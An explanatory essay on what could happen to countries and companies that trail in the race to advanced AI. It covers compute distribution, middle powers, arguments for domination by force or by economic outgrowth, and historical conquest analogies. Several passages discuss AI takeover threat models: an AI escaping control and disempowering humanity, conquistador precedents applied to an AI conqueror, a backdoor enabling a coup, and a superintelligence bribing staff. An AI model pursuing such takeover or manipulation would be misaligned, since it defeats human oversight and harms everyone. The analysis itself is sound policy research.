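# What could happen to those who fall behind in the race to advanced AI

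## Who trails in the AI race and what could happen to them

The AI race is the competition to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks. The competitors are a few companies, mostly American or Chinese, and the governments that back or regulate them. The two milestones people in the field usually name are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, and superintelligence, which is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

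The leader is the state or company with the most capable AI at a given time, and a trailing actor is any state or company behind it. Most trailing actors are not racing. Peru, for example, has no plan to build superintelligence, but it will be affected if someone else does. Forecasts of the effects range from somewhat slower growth than the leader's to the death of everyone, even though the forecasters often agree on who is ahead today.

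### Where the computing power and the models are

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, needs computing power ("compute") from very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses customs records and production data to estimate where these chips go. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. The American share seems to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, puts it at 60–63% a year for 2022 to 2024 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

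These shares are by location, but people can use a data centre from another continent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about its own map, on which Britain, Germany and Japan, once strong in supercomputing, play marginal roles. The gap between location and use is large for China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected about 24% of China's capacity at the end of 2026 to come from data centres abroad, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, which cites Deutsche Welle. Smuggling also makes China's capacity harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 were equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two independent estimates of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China,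 but warns that the figure is reliable only to within a factor of ten. OpenAI alone used roughly 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The United States and China also produce the most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. It uses Epoch AI's hand-picked list, which includes models for their historical interest or citations as well as their performance. American developers made every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index from 2023 to at least the end of 2025, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. The commentator Dror Poleg, who charts Epoch's database by country, finds that the United States and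 China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

Some countries are much further behind than others. China has a full AI industry but a shortage of chips. South Korea has a few good models, and most countries have none.

### Four kinds of trailing actor

**The rival superpower** is currently China, but would be the United States if China pulled ahead. It has more independence to lose than anyone else. Today it can refuse the leader almost anything because it has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. The leader would take away that capability if its AI could find the missiles, shoot them down or disable their controls. Much of the argument about domination by force depends on whether any AI could do this.

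China's bargaining position is good except in chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, a chapter adapted from a 2026 book on AI and geopolitics, describes how China needs Nvidia's chips while Nvidia needs minerals whose supply China dominates. China also generates twice as much electricity as the United States, and about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations, against 32% for American ones. But Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

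**Middle powers.** A middle power is a state that has substantial economic, military or supply-chain strength but cannot match the United States or China in frontier AI. *Capability club*, a European Council on Foreign Relations commentary, counts the European Union, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea among them. Russia also fits the definition. Several of these states have nuclear weapons, so they are harder to coerce than one would expect from their AI industries alone.

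Middle powers' first fear is losing frontier access, the permission and practical ability to use the most capable models, which someone else usually builds and hosts. ECFR sees two ways to secure it. A middle power can align itself with Washington or Beijing and risk being pressured later, as Britain was when the United States used its technological lead to demand concessions on trade and regulation. Or it can build its own models, but the cost is probably prohibitive for any one of these countries, so the commentary recommends that they pool their money.

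Some middle powers hold a part of the supply chain that nobody can yet replace. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print these chips, and Japan produces roughly 90% of two materials that chipmakers need, photoresists and fluorinated polyimides. The Council on Foreign Relations considers these chokepoints a source of real power but warns that they depend on stable trade. They may also lose value over time. American subsidies have drawn TSMC to Arizona, though the United States is still expected to have only about 28% of leading-edge chipmaking by 2032. If superintelligence is a serious possibility, a greater worry is that a sufficiently advanced AI could design a way around a chokepoint, and the country that holds it would lose its bargaining power when it most needed it.

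Hosting other people's data centres gives a country less leverage. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightened its chip licensing rules for Southeast Asia on November 19, 2026 (The Rakyat Post, *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*, 2026).

**Countries with little AI industry.** According to World Bank figures quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, high-income countries have 17% of the world's people and 77% of its capacity in shared commercial data centres, while low-income countries have less than 0.1% of that capacity. Countries with little AI industry could lose the chance to catch up, and whatever say they now have over the technology their hospitals, schools and ministries run on.

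These countries have little to bargain with. A few have minerals, and nearly all have some choice of supplier as long as more than one power wants their business. They lose that choice if one supplier pulls far enough ahead. American models drew 93% of the world's visits to chatbot sites in August 2025, according to a RAND study that the Council cites, but Chinese models gained most in Russia, the Middle East, Africa and South America.

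A trailing company can lose its customers, staff, investors and eventually its independence. Unlike a state, it has no territory to lose, and it can sell itself or go into another business. A company that is behind in models can also rent computing capacity to those ahead. SpaceXAI probably had the least compute of the five leading American developers at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but its parent SpaceX now rents out some of its capacity to customers that include Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute.

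What happens to a company may depend more on its country than on its rank among developers. The leading country's government will probably protect even its fifth-best developer, while the best developer in a trailing country is exposed to whatever happens to that country.

### From lower income to extinction

The bad outcomes that writers on this subject have in mind differ enormously, and the word "lose" hides the difference. From mild to total, they are:

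1. **Lower relative income.** The trailing actor grows, but the leader grows faster.
2. **Dependence.** Its economy, public services or defence run on AI that someone else can withdraw. Nobody has to threaten anything for this to hold.
3. **Coercion.** The leader does threaten, with a cut-off or with force, and gets concessions the trailing actor would otherwise have refused.
4. **Loss of sovereignty.** The state may keep its flag and its parliament, but an outsider decides its defence, its alliances and which technologies it may own.
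5. **War.** This includes preventive attack, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Either side might start it.
6. **Extinction or permanent disempowerment.** Everyone dies, or people survive without any prospect of deciding their own future again.

The order is approximate. A short war could harm a country less than a permanent loss of sovereignty, and a war might also cause that loss. One outcome doesn't necessarily lead to the next. Many countries have depended on foreign oil for decades without anyone taking over their foreign policy. The usual cause of the last outcome in this literature is loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own aims and its developers can no longer correct or stop it. Unlike the other outcomes, this would also harm the leader's own population.

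People often confuse relative and absolute loss. An actor suffers an absolute loss if it ends up worse off than before, and a relative loss if it ends up further behind someone else. Imagine a country whose economy is a twentieth the size of the leader's. Over some decades its output grows tenfold, while the leader's grows a thousandfold. Its people have ten times their old income, with the housing and medicine that this buys, so by any ordinary measure of welfare AI has made them much better off. But if both states spend the same share of output on defence, the leader now outspends the country two thousand to one, up from twenty to one. The country has lost all say over its own security, and keeps its borders and alliances only as long as the leader tolerates them.

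Relative loss matters so much for security because an army's usefulness depends on the army it might have to face, whereas a vaccine works equally well whoever else has it. So an economist who predicts that poor countries will gain from AI and a strategist who predicts that they will lose their independence may both be right. On income alone, the Council on Foreign Relations expects poorer countries to benefit at least indirectly from faster world growth, but leaves open whether the gap between them and rich countries will widen.

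### Two kinds of assumption

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the extreme case a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead in technology and anything else that matters, large enough to allow complete world domination. Whoever holds this advantage might never use it. If one decision-maker does stand above all others and can prevent any threat to its supremacy, Bostrom calls that world a "singleton". A singleton could be a tyranny or a world federation that everyone had joined freely.

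Experts disagree about whether anyone will gain such an advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts their public statements into three camps. The dominance camp expects the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over the rest. The extinction camp expects superintelligence to escape human control and kill or permanently disempower everyone. The replacement camp expects AI to take over much human work without giving any one actor the weapons to prevail over all others. The paper acknowledges that the camps overlap and that many experts hedge.

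These camps disagree mainly about **what the leader could do**. Automated AI research, in which AI does the work of improving AI, might make a small lead grow until nobody could close it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology to those who did not invent it, would narrow the lead through trade, copying, independent work or theft. The camps also disagree about whether the leader could turn superior AI into weapons that defeat a nuclear deterrent, or into an economy so large that weapons hardly matter. The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they disagree about whether the leader could control what it has built.

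The other kind of assumption concerns **what the leader would want to do**, which the three camps leave mostly open. A leader might want to conquer others, demand tribute, share the benefits widely, or just be left alone. If it promised restraint, the outcome would depend on whether the promise was a credible commitment, one that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would do the leader too much harm. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay series *Situational Awareness* Amadori and colleagues cite as a main source for the dominance camp, thinks superintelligence would leave every rival military hopelessly outclassed. Yet he wants the United States to use that prospect to offer China a deal, in which China would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the benefits and a guarantee of non-interference. China would keep its government under that deal, but would lose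 it if a leader with the same technology wanted conquest.

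## The view that the winner could dominate everyone by force

China would have a reason to accept Aschenbrenner's deal only if the United States could defeat it if it refused. He thinks superintelligence would make this possible and even easy. The others who hold this view also expect the first state with superintelligence to be able to disarm every other state, including the nuclear powers.

Something like this view has reached American politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The slogan could refer to competition for markets as well as for military supremacy, so the case for domination has to come from people who have stated it explicitly.

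### Why a lead of months might be enough

The best-known version of this view is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024. He expects the leader to have billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones. Put to work on weapons, they would make a century of military progress in less than ten years. As robots took over physical work, the leader's economy could also grow by tens of percent a year, which would let it build enormous numbers of the new weapons.

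Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. It also had plenty of time to dig in, and attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender. Yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. Over the whole war, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in conventional military technology, such as guided munitions, sensors and tank sights.

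Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so he needs a further argument for China. He argues that better sensors would find its submarines and mobile launchers. Stealthy drones the size of mice would sabotage its missiles on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. He thinks this would probably be enough to destroy a nuclear deterrent without significant casualties on the leader's side.

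If a century of progress took a decade, ten times the usual pace, a lead of two and a half years would produce a 25-year gap in weapons, like the one in the Gulf War. That is within Aschenbrenner's own figure of one to three years. But Epoch AI measured an average Chinese lag of only seven months, and an opinion piece from April 2026, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, puts the American lead at two to three months. At ten times the usual pace, a seven-month lead would amount to less than six years of weapons development. Progress would have to run at more than forty times the usual pace for that lead to amount to 25 years.

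Aschenbrenner also claims that "mere months" could be decisive, but for a different reason. If AI improves AI fast enough, a few months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The leader might then win before building any new industry, by using its first superintelligences to disable rival militaries through hacking or to threaten their leaders with small drone swarms. He calls this plausible and qualifies it with "perhaps". This claim is much more speculative than the other, because it depends almost entirely on hacking into military systems that their owners have strong reasons to isolate.

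Some later versions of the argument don't require superintelligence. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* proposes that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with an AI lead could then afford enough hardware to make a disarming nuclear strike realistic, while countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. An OpenAI paper on international security examines what "a century of military science occurring every decade" would mean for American nuclear submarines. Before the last of twelve planned boats first deployed, military science would already be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that boat's service life. The paper uses this example to illustrate the pace and doesn't predict when or whether it will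 come.

### Three outcomes and the Vassal's Wager

Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, who also wrote the paper on the three doctrines, turned the argument into a general model in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). They assume that states fail to agree on preventing dangerous AI, and they focus on the case in which AI automates the main bottlenecks of AI research. After that point in their model, every strategically important capability depends on how good an actor's strongest AI is at AI research. Whoever has the best AI also improves it fastest, so the gap can only widen. They think this makes a future of fast AI progress easier to predict than most, because access to AI outweighs the other influences on geopolitics.

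Superpowers that understand this will race, with heavy state backing, and if overwhelming AI is feasible the race ends in one of three ways:

1. One superpower wins and dominates everyone else permanently.
2. A trailing superpower sees that it is about to lose and attacks while it still can, which starts a war between major powers.
3. Someone loses control of a powerful AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

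According to the summary of *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the trailing superpower is likely to attack if AI progress is predictable or if it can observe the leader's research. A leader that hides its programme well enough may get past the danger point before anyone reacts. Openness therefore makes war more likely in this model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to respond to a bid for dominance with preventive sabotage, but they hope that the prospect of it will deter the bid.

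Middle powers fare badly in the model. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding parts of the supply chain, but the paper predicts that superpowers would replace those parts at home within a few years. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but the leader might not believe the threat, because AI research has no clear line for a rival to cross and a nuclear strike can't be scaled down to punish a small step.

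The remaining strategy, called the **Vassal's Wager**, is for a middle power to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron gets to overwhelming AI first, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rivals, and afterwards respects its ally's sovereignty even though nobody could force it to. If a middle power gives its patron an even chance of winning the race and puts the probability of each of the other three conditions at 0.8, the wager has about a one in four chance of success (0.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.26).

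These are poor odds, but the alternatives may not be better. A neutral country runs the same risk from an AI that escapes control, and a war between superpowers would probably hurt it too. It gains from neutrality mainly if its refusal slows the race down. A post from the research organisation Forethought suggests a less passive alliance, in which democratic middle powers help the United States beat China but use its need for them as leverage. They would have to get their terms early, because the United States would no longer need their help after it won. Under the model's assumptions, they would then have no recourse if it broke its word.

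The model's conclusions depend on a single factor. The paper says that if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research, the future becomes much harder to predict, and it offers no detailed forecast for that case. It does warn that weaker AI might still undermine mutual assured destruction, and might also leave middle powers with less diplomatic weight if companies in the superpowers automated large parts of their economies.

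### Turning AGI into power

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replied that Amodei had asserted this more than he had shown it. Bauschard asked how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances would stop mattering.

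The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has tried to answer the first of these questions. Jacob Stokes, who wrote CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), takes it as given that AGI exists or is about to, and looks at how Washington or Beijing could gain or lose power as a result. He proposes five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information environment
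- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
- political effects further downstream

The last two could weaken the state that built the AGI, for example if mass unemployment set its citizens against each other. For the first three to work, a state has to find particular tasks at which AGI is both capable and cheaper than the alternatives, and Stokes thinks states might sometimes fail to turn capability into power in this way. He concludes that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant.

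This contradicts Aschenbrenner less than it seems to, because Stokes is writing about AI at roughly human level and Aschenbrenner about systems far beyond it. Someone could agree with Stokes that a country with AGI still has to build the factories and train the army, and also agree with Aschenbrenner that a superintelligence would find a much quicker way. They disagree about whether the leader's AI would stay at the human level long enough for ordinary obstacles to matter.

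Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, one has it alone, and both have it. He adds that the phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. The model of Amadori and his co-authors assumes that the trailing superpower will recognize its last chance to attack, which would be harder if the phases blurred. However, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if a large lead in AI took months or years to develop, China would probably have time to notice and respond.

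According to CNAS, China hasn't so far organised its AI effort around AGI the way Silicon Valley has, and it might never do so, although AGI is moving up the government's list of priorities. Rendall and colleagues also see no sign yet that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. But Chinese officials can read in *Superpowers and AGI* that the United States should rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and should prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. They can also read the plan in *Situational Awareness* to offer China terms once it knows that it cannot win. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that the options for a country that has fallen behind range from cyberattack to missile strikes.

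A sensor network that protects American ships from Chinese submarines can also find those submarines for a first strike, and interceptors that stop a Chinese attack can also stop Chinese retaliation. American strategists may think of these systems as insurance, but a Chinese planner who sees the United States building both has no good way to tell whether their purpose is defensive, and it would be imprudent to assume so.

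### Six links

The argument for domination by force has six links. All of them have to hold:

1. **AI automates AI research.** Rendall and colleagues think that the large role of coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of this.
2. **Nobody closes the lead.** Aschenbrenner is less sure of this than one might expect. He warned in 2024 that China could simply steal the key algorithms, or the finished models, unless American companies greatly improved their security.
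3. **The leader turns its lead into superior weapons in time.** New designs still have to go through testing, procurement and production, and the leader has to finish before its rivals catch up or attack.
4. **The leader neutralises nuclear retaliation or avoids it.** IAPS doubts that even an early superintelligence could do this before rivals noticed, partly because states can keep their nuclear command systems off every outside network.
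5. **The leader keeps control of its AI.** This is where the dominance camp parts from the extinction camp. There is a purely human version of the problem too. Amadori and colleagues describe "snap coups", in which a small group inside the winning country uses the AI to seize power, perhaps through a backdoor that one engineer put in.
6. **The leader chooses to dominate.** Aschenbrenner would rather it offered a deal.

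If the links were independent, one could multiply their probabilities. Six links at 0.9 each give 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, so a person who is 90% sure of every step should think the conclusion only slightly more likely than not. At 0.7 each, the total is about 0.12. A single weak link can lower the total just as much, since five links at 0.9 and one at 0.2 also give about 0.12. Someone could therefore accept nearly the whole argument and still reject its conclusion because they doubt one step, such as whether the winner could neutralize its rivals' submarines.

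However, the links are not independent. The first four all depend on how capable AI becomes and how quickly, which is the single factor in the model of Amadori and his co-authors. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that each of the six links has a probability of 0.9 if progress is fast and 0.5 if it is slow. The average for each link is still 0.7, but the probability that all six hold is now the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, about 0.27, which is more than twice the figure for independent links. People who expect an intelligence explosion may think that if the first link holds, the next few will mostly follow from it, so their estimates don't necessarily rest on an error in arithmetic.

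Control probably moves in the opposite direction, because fast progress leaves developers less time to make an AI safe, and a more capable AI is harder to restrain. If the first four links stay as they were, but control has a probability of 0.5 when progress is fast and 0.9 when it is slow, and the leader's choice has a probability of 0.7 in both cases, the total falls to about 0.13, almost back to its value with independent links. These numbers are invented for illustration, but an estimate of the danger evidently depends as much on how the links are correlated as on how probable each one is.

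There is an exact way to do the calculation. One asks of each link how likely it is supposing that all the earlier ones hold, and multiplies the answers:

P(domination) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

The fourth link, for instance, is harder to estimate than it looks, because one has to set aside today's submarines and missile defences and imagine a leader that has already automated AI research, kept its lead and built superior weapons. A sceptic who puts it at 0.05 because present-day radar can't find submarines has ignored those conditions, though an expert who accounted for them might still give a low number. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures a nuclear power could take.

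A low total should not reassure a trailing actor very much. If the fifth link breaks, the leader's AI has escaped, so the leader dominates no one, but everybody may die. If the second breaks because the trailing superpower bombed the leader's data centres, there is a major war. The chain also leaves out shortcuts. In the Foundation for American Innovation's scenario, cheap hardware threatens the nuclear deterrent even though AI has only assisted researchers, not replaced them.

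### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In the Gulf War, a superpower with many allies beat one medium-sized country. A leader that wanted to dominate the world would have to beat opponents who together were much bigger than itself. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used sixteenth-century cases of this kind to argue against the assumption that nobody can take over the world without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. He was mainly concerned with an AI as the conqueror, but the argument would also apply to a state armed with AI.

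The winner might not need an enormous lead in AI to dominate everyone by force, if past conquests made with modest advantages in technology and strategy are a guide. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred men and overthrew the Aztec Empire in about two years. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with fewer than two hundred. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, set out to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing strategic ports, and had largely succeeded by 1513. His country, Portugal, was tiny and had no obvious technological superiority over India, China or the Middle East, apart from a few things such as ships and guns.

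One reply is that the conquerors succeeded mostly because of disease. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before Cortés took it, and an epidemic may have set off the Inca civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo correctly answers that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and concludes that it can't have been the main explanation for the three conquests. But the three may have different explanations. Disease helped Cortés and Pizarro, who took the heartlands of whole empires, whereas Afonso took ports and sea lanes. The case without disease is therefore a precedent more for controlling trade routes than for conquering great states.

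Another reply is that Cortés relied on local allies. By Kokotajlo's own account, Cortés's army was 98% native even while he was still fighting the Aztecs, so it is misleading to say that several hundred Spaniards defeated an empire. Kokotajlo thinks this strengthens the precedent, because it shows that a small force with an advantage can recruit the rest of its army from the people it is conquering. He has a point, since a leader in AI wouldn't have to be stronger than the whole world if it could get half the world to fight the other half. But the leader would then depend on politics to use its advantage. Its opponents would have to hate each other more than they feared the leader, and they might not if they saw the danger coming.

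The Aztecs and the Incas knew almost nothing about the people who attacked them, whereas the United States and China have watched each other's AI programmes for years. The two empires also could not retaliate against Spain. Sixteenth-century history provides no evidence about the fourth link.

The choice of cases also matters. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them survived. An estimate of how often small forces topple large states would have to count expeditions like his, and three famous successes can only show that it is possible. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he was no historian, that he hadn't studied the cases in detail, and that they prove nothing about AI. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he had since read more history and his overall opinion was the same.

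Middle powers may learn the most from Spain's native allies in the conquest of Mexico. Tlaxcala, a state at war with the Aztecs, supplied many of the soldiers who took the Aztec capital. Spain rewarded it with privileges that other native peoples did not get, but Tlaxcala still spent the next three centuries in the Spanish empire.

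## The view that the leader could outgrow everyone without force

A leader might be able to dominate the world without attacking anyone. If its economy grew much faster than all the others for long enough, it would eventually produce nearly everything. Its rivals would keep their borders, armies and governments but have very little influence. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, develops this idea in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative and tentative. He considers only whether the economics would allow it, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

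### How a lead in output could widen

In recent history, countries' output has grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. When economies grow exponentially at the same rate, their relative sizes stay fixed. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one, it will still be eight times as large in a century.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this once it also automates physical work. Today a country can spend its output on more machines, but it can't manufacture people to operate them, so each additional machine adds less than the one before. AI systems and robots are workers that a factory can make. More output would then pay for more labour, which would produce more output. Together with feedback loops that already exist, such as the extra research a richer economy can afford, this could make the growth rate itself rise over time. Davidson calls this superexponential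 growth and illustrates it with a formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k Y₀ t)

Here Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose the world consists of two economies with outputs of 60 and 40, they don't trade or copy each other's technology, and k is 0.0005 a year. The larger starts out growing at 3% a year and the smaller at 2%. After 30 years the larger has reached 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600, and the smaller 40 / (1 − 0.6) = 100.

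| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | about 118 | 6% | 98% |

A few months after year 33, the formula gives the larger economy infinite output. The smaller economy has nearly tripled by then, so it has grown in absolute terms while falling further behind. No real economy could produce infinite output, so the formula can only describe a period of acceleration before physical limits slow growth.

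The same result is easier to see as a delay, with the smaller economy following the larger one's path about 17 years behind. That delay matters much more when output doubles every year or two than when it grows by 3% a year. Davidson gives a similar example, in which a country with a 50% larger economy is 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years are seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

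### Trade and missing inputs

The formula treats each country as self-contained, but countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries while they kept trading with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this objection and changes his claim to say that a country or trading bloc can outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output.

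He suggests that a lead in AI could raise the United States above half of world output, citing Britain, whose share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States now produces a third as much as the rest of the world combined. If its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be about 73%. The same calculation would give China two thirds.

This is a weak precedent. Britain's rise took four centuries, most of them before its factories mattered much. By the end, Britain still produced less than a tenth of the world's output. A country can go from 1% to 8% without greatly reducing anyone else's share, but the United States could reach 73% only if all other countries' combined share fell from three quarters to about a quarter.

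Davidson's other way for the United States to pass half of world output is an alliance. By his rounded figures, the United States has 25% of world output, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%. Together they have 50.5%, so any one of the allies, even Australia, could end the majority by leaving. Middle powers would therefore have leverage at the start, but they would lose it if AI raised the American share alone above half.

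Another objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader that produced more than half of the world's output before would still do so afterwards, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader might not have to end trade at all, because other countries would know it could withstand the loss and might agree to trade on its terms. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one.

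But the reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader produces 60% of world output, and the break cuts its output to a third of what it was but cuts the rest of the world's only by half. Each side then produces 20% of the original world total, and the leader has lost its majority. Which side would suffer more depends on who holds the scarce inputs when the break comes, and today several of the scarcest are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

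### Diffusion

Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that technology spreads. Countries behind the technological frontier can copy what the leader has to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that already existed. AI spreads in this way too. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing that the model gave better answers when it had more computing power to reason with. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques.

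To stop diffusion, the leader's government would have to ban much ordinary business. It would have to keep its best models away from foreign customers, who could otherwise train their own models on the outputs, and stop exports of new robots, chips and phones, which buyers could take apart to learn how they work. It would also have to keep out spies and hackers, and prevent its companies from publishing much about what they had achieved.

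The leader's own companies would lose a lot of money if they couldn't sell AI services abroad. Davidson expects AI to be most valuable in combination with human workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI company could earn a lot by instructing workers in German factories on how to build better robots. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. Even if the American company kept most of the income, German engineers would have direct access to the robots.

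Each such deal enriches both companies but leaves the leader's country with a smaller share of future world output, which no company has a reason to care about. So a government that wanted to outgrow the world would have to forbid trades that would make its own people richer. It would also have to exclude friendly democracies, which many Americans would find repugnant.

Davidson doubts that the United States as it is now would make this effort, though a small group that had seized the state might. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that tries to outgrow authoritarian countries, since the export controls on AI chips are already a step towards it. Washington has also restricted a finished model, putting temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after release because of the model's hacking abilities (Binder, 2026, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*).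 But keeping one model from foreigners for a short time is much easier than keeping a whole economy's technology from them for years.

### Splitting the winning bloc

Davidson also considers an objection about precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a world in which nobody outgrows anybody.

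He lists several reasons why it might happen anyway. The members might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or they might use AI to make credible commitments never to split again. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, because no part of the bloc would later find an equally good reason to exclude the rest. And a single country doesn't face the problem, because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

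The reply about ideology should worry American allies more than it comforts them. In the bloc described above, the United States has 25 of the 50.5 points, or 49.5% of its output. Once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, the United States and Australia together would have a majority of its output and could in principle outgrow the other members. The allies would be relying on American goodwill, as in the Vassal's Wager.

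### How large a head start?

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in the comments on Davidson's essay that the leader's technology would spread too slowly to matter. People take apart a foreign product, work out how it was made and adapt their own factories at human speed. If the leader's AIs were making progress at 100 times the normal pace, the product would be obsolete long before anyone had copied it. Espionage would also get harder, because the secrets would be with AIs in a data centre instead of with thousands of employees whom a spy could recruit. Kokotajlo thought that even a small country could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He wrote that a head start of years would definitely be enough, and a head start of months might be.

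Davidson replied that the others would have AI too, and that if AI makes inventing something 100 times faster, it should make copying it at least that much faster, since the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo agreed that the spread of technology would speed up almost as much as invention if both sides had superintelligence, but he was thinking of a period when only the leader had it.

Davidson estimated that in a very fast takeoff, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times faster. He conceded that Germany, using Chinese AI six months behind the frontier, might then be unable to copy American products in time. But he expects the rapid software progress to end eventually, after which Germany would have AI about as good as the leader's. Germany could then catch up during the build-up of factories and robots,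 if that still had years to go.

They still disagree about how soon the physical economy would start growing rapidly. Kokotajlo expects the growth in factories to overlap with the growth in intelligence, so that within six months the leader could already have most of the physical capital that matters. That would require machines to reproduce themselves within about three months, and Davidson thinks it is hard to know whether they could do so that soon. They also disagree about companies such as ASML. Davidson thinks ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader and wait six months for a rival to catch up. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligence to get around a refusal, for example by buying the company, bribing its staff or paying its suppliers to work for the leader.

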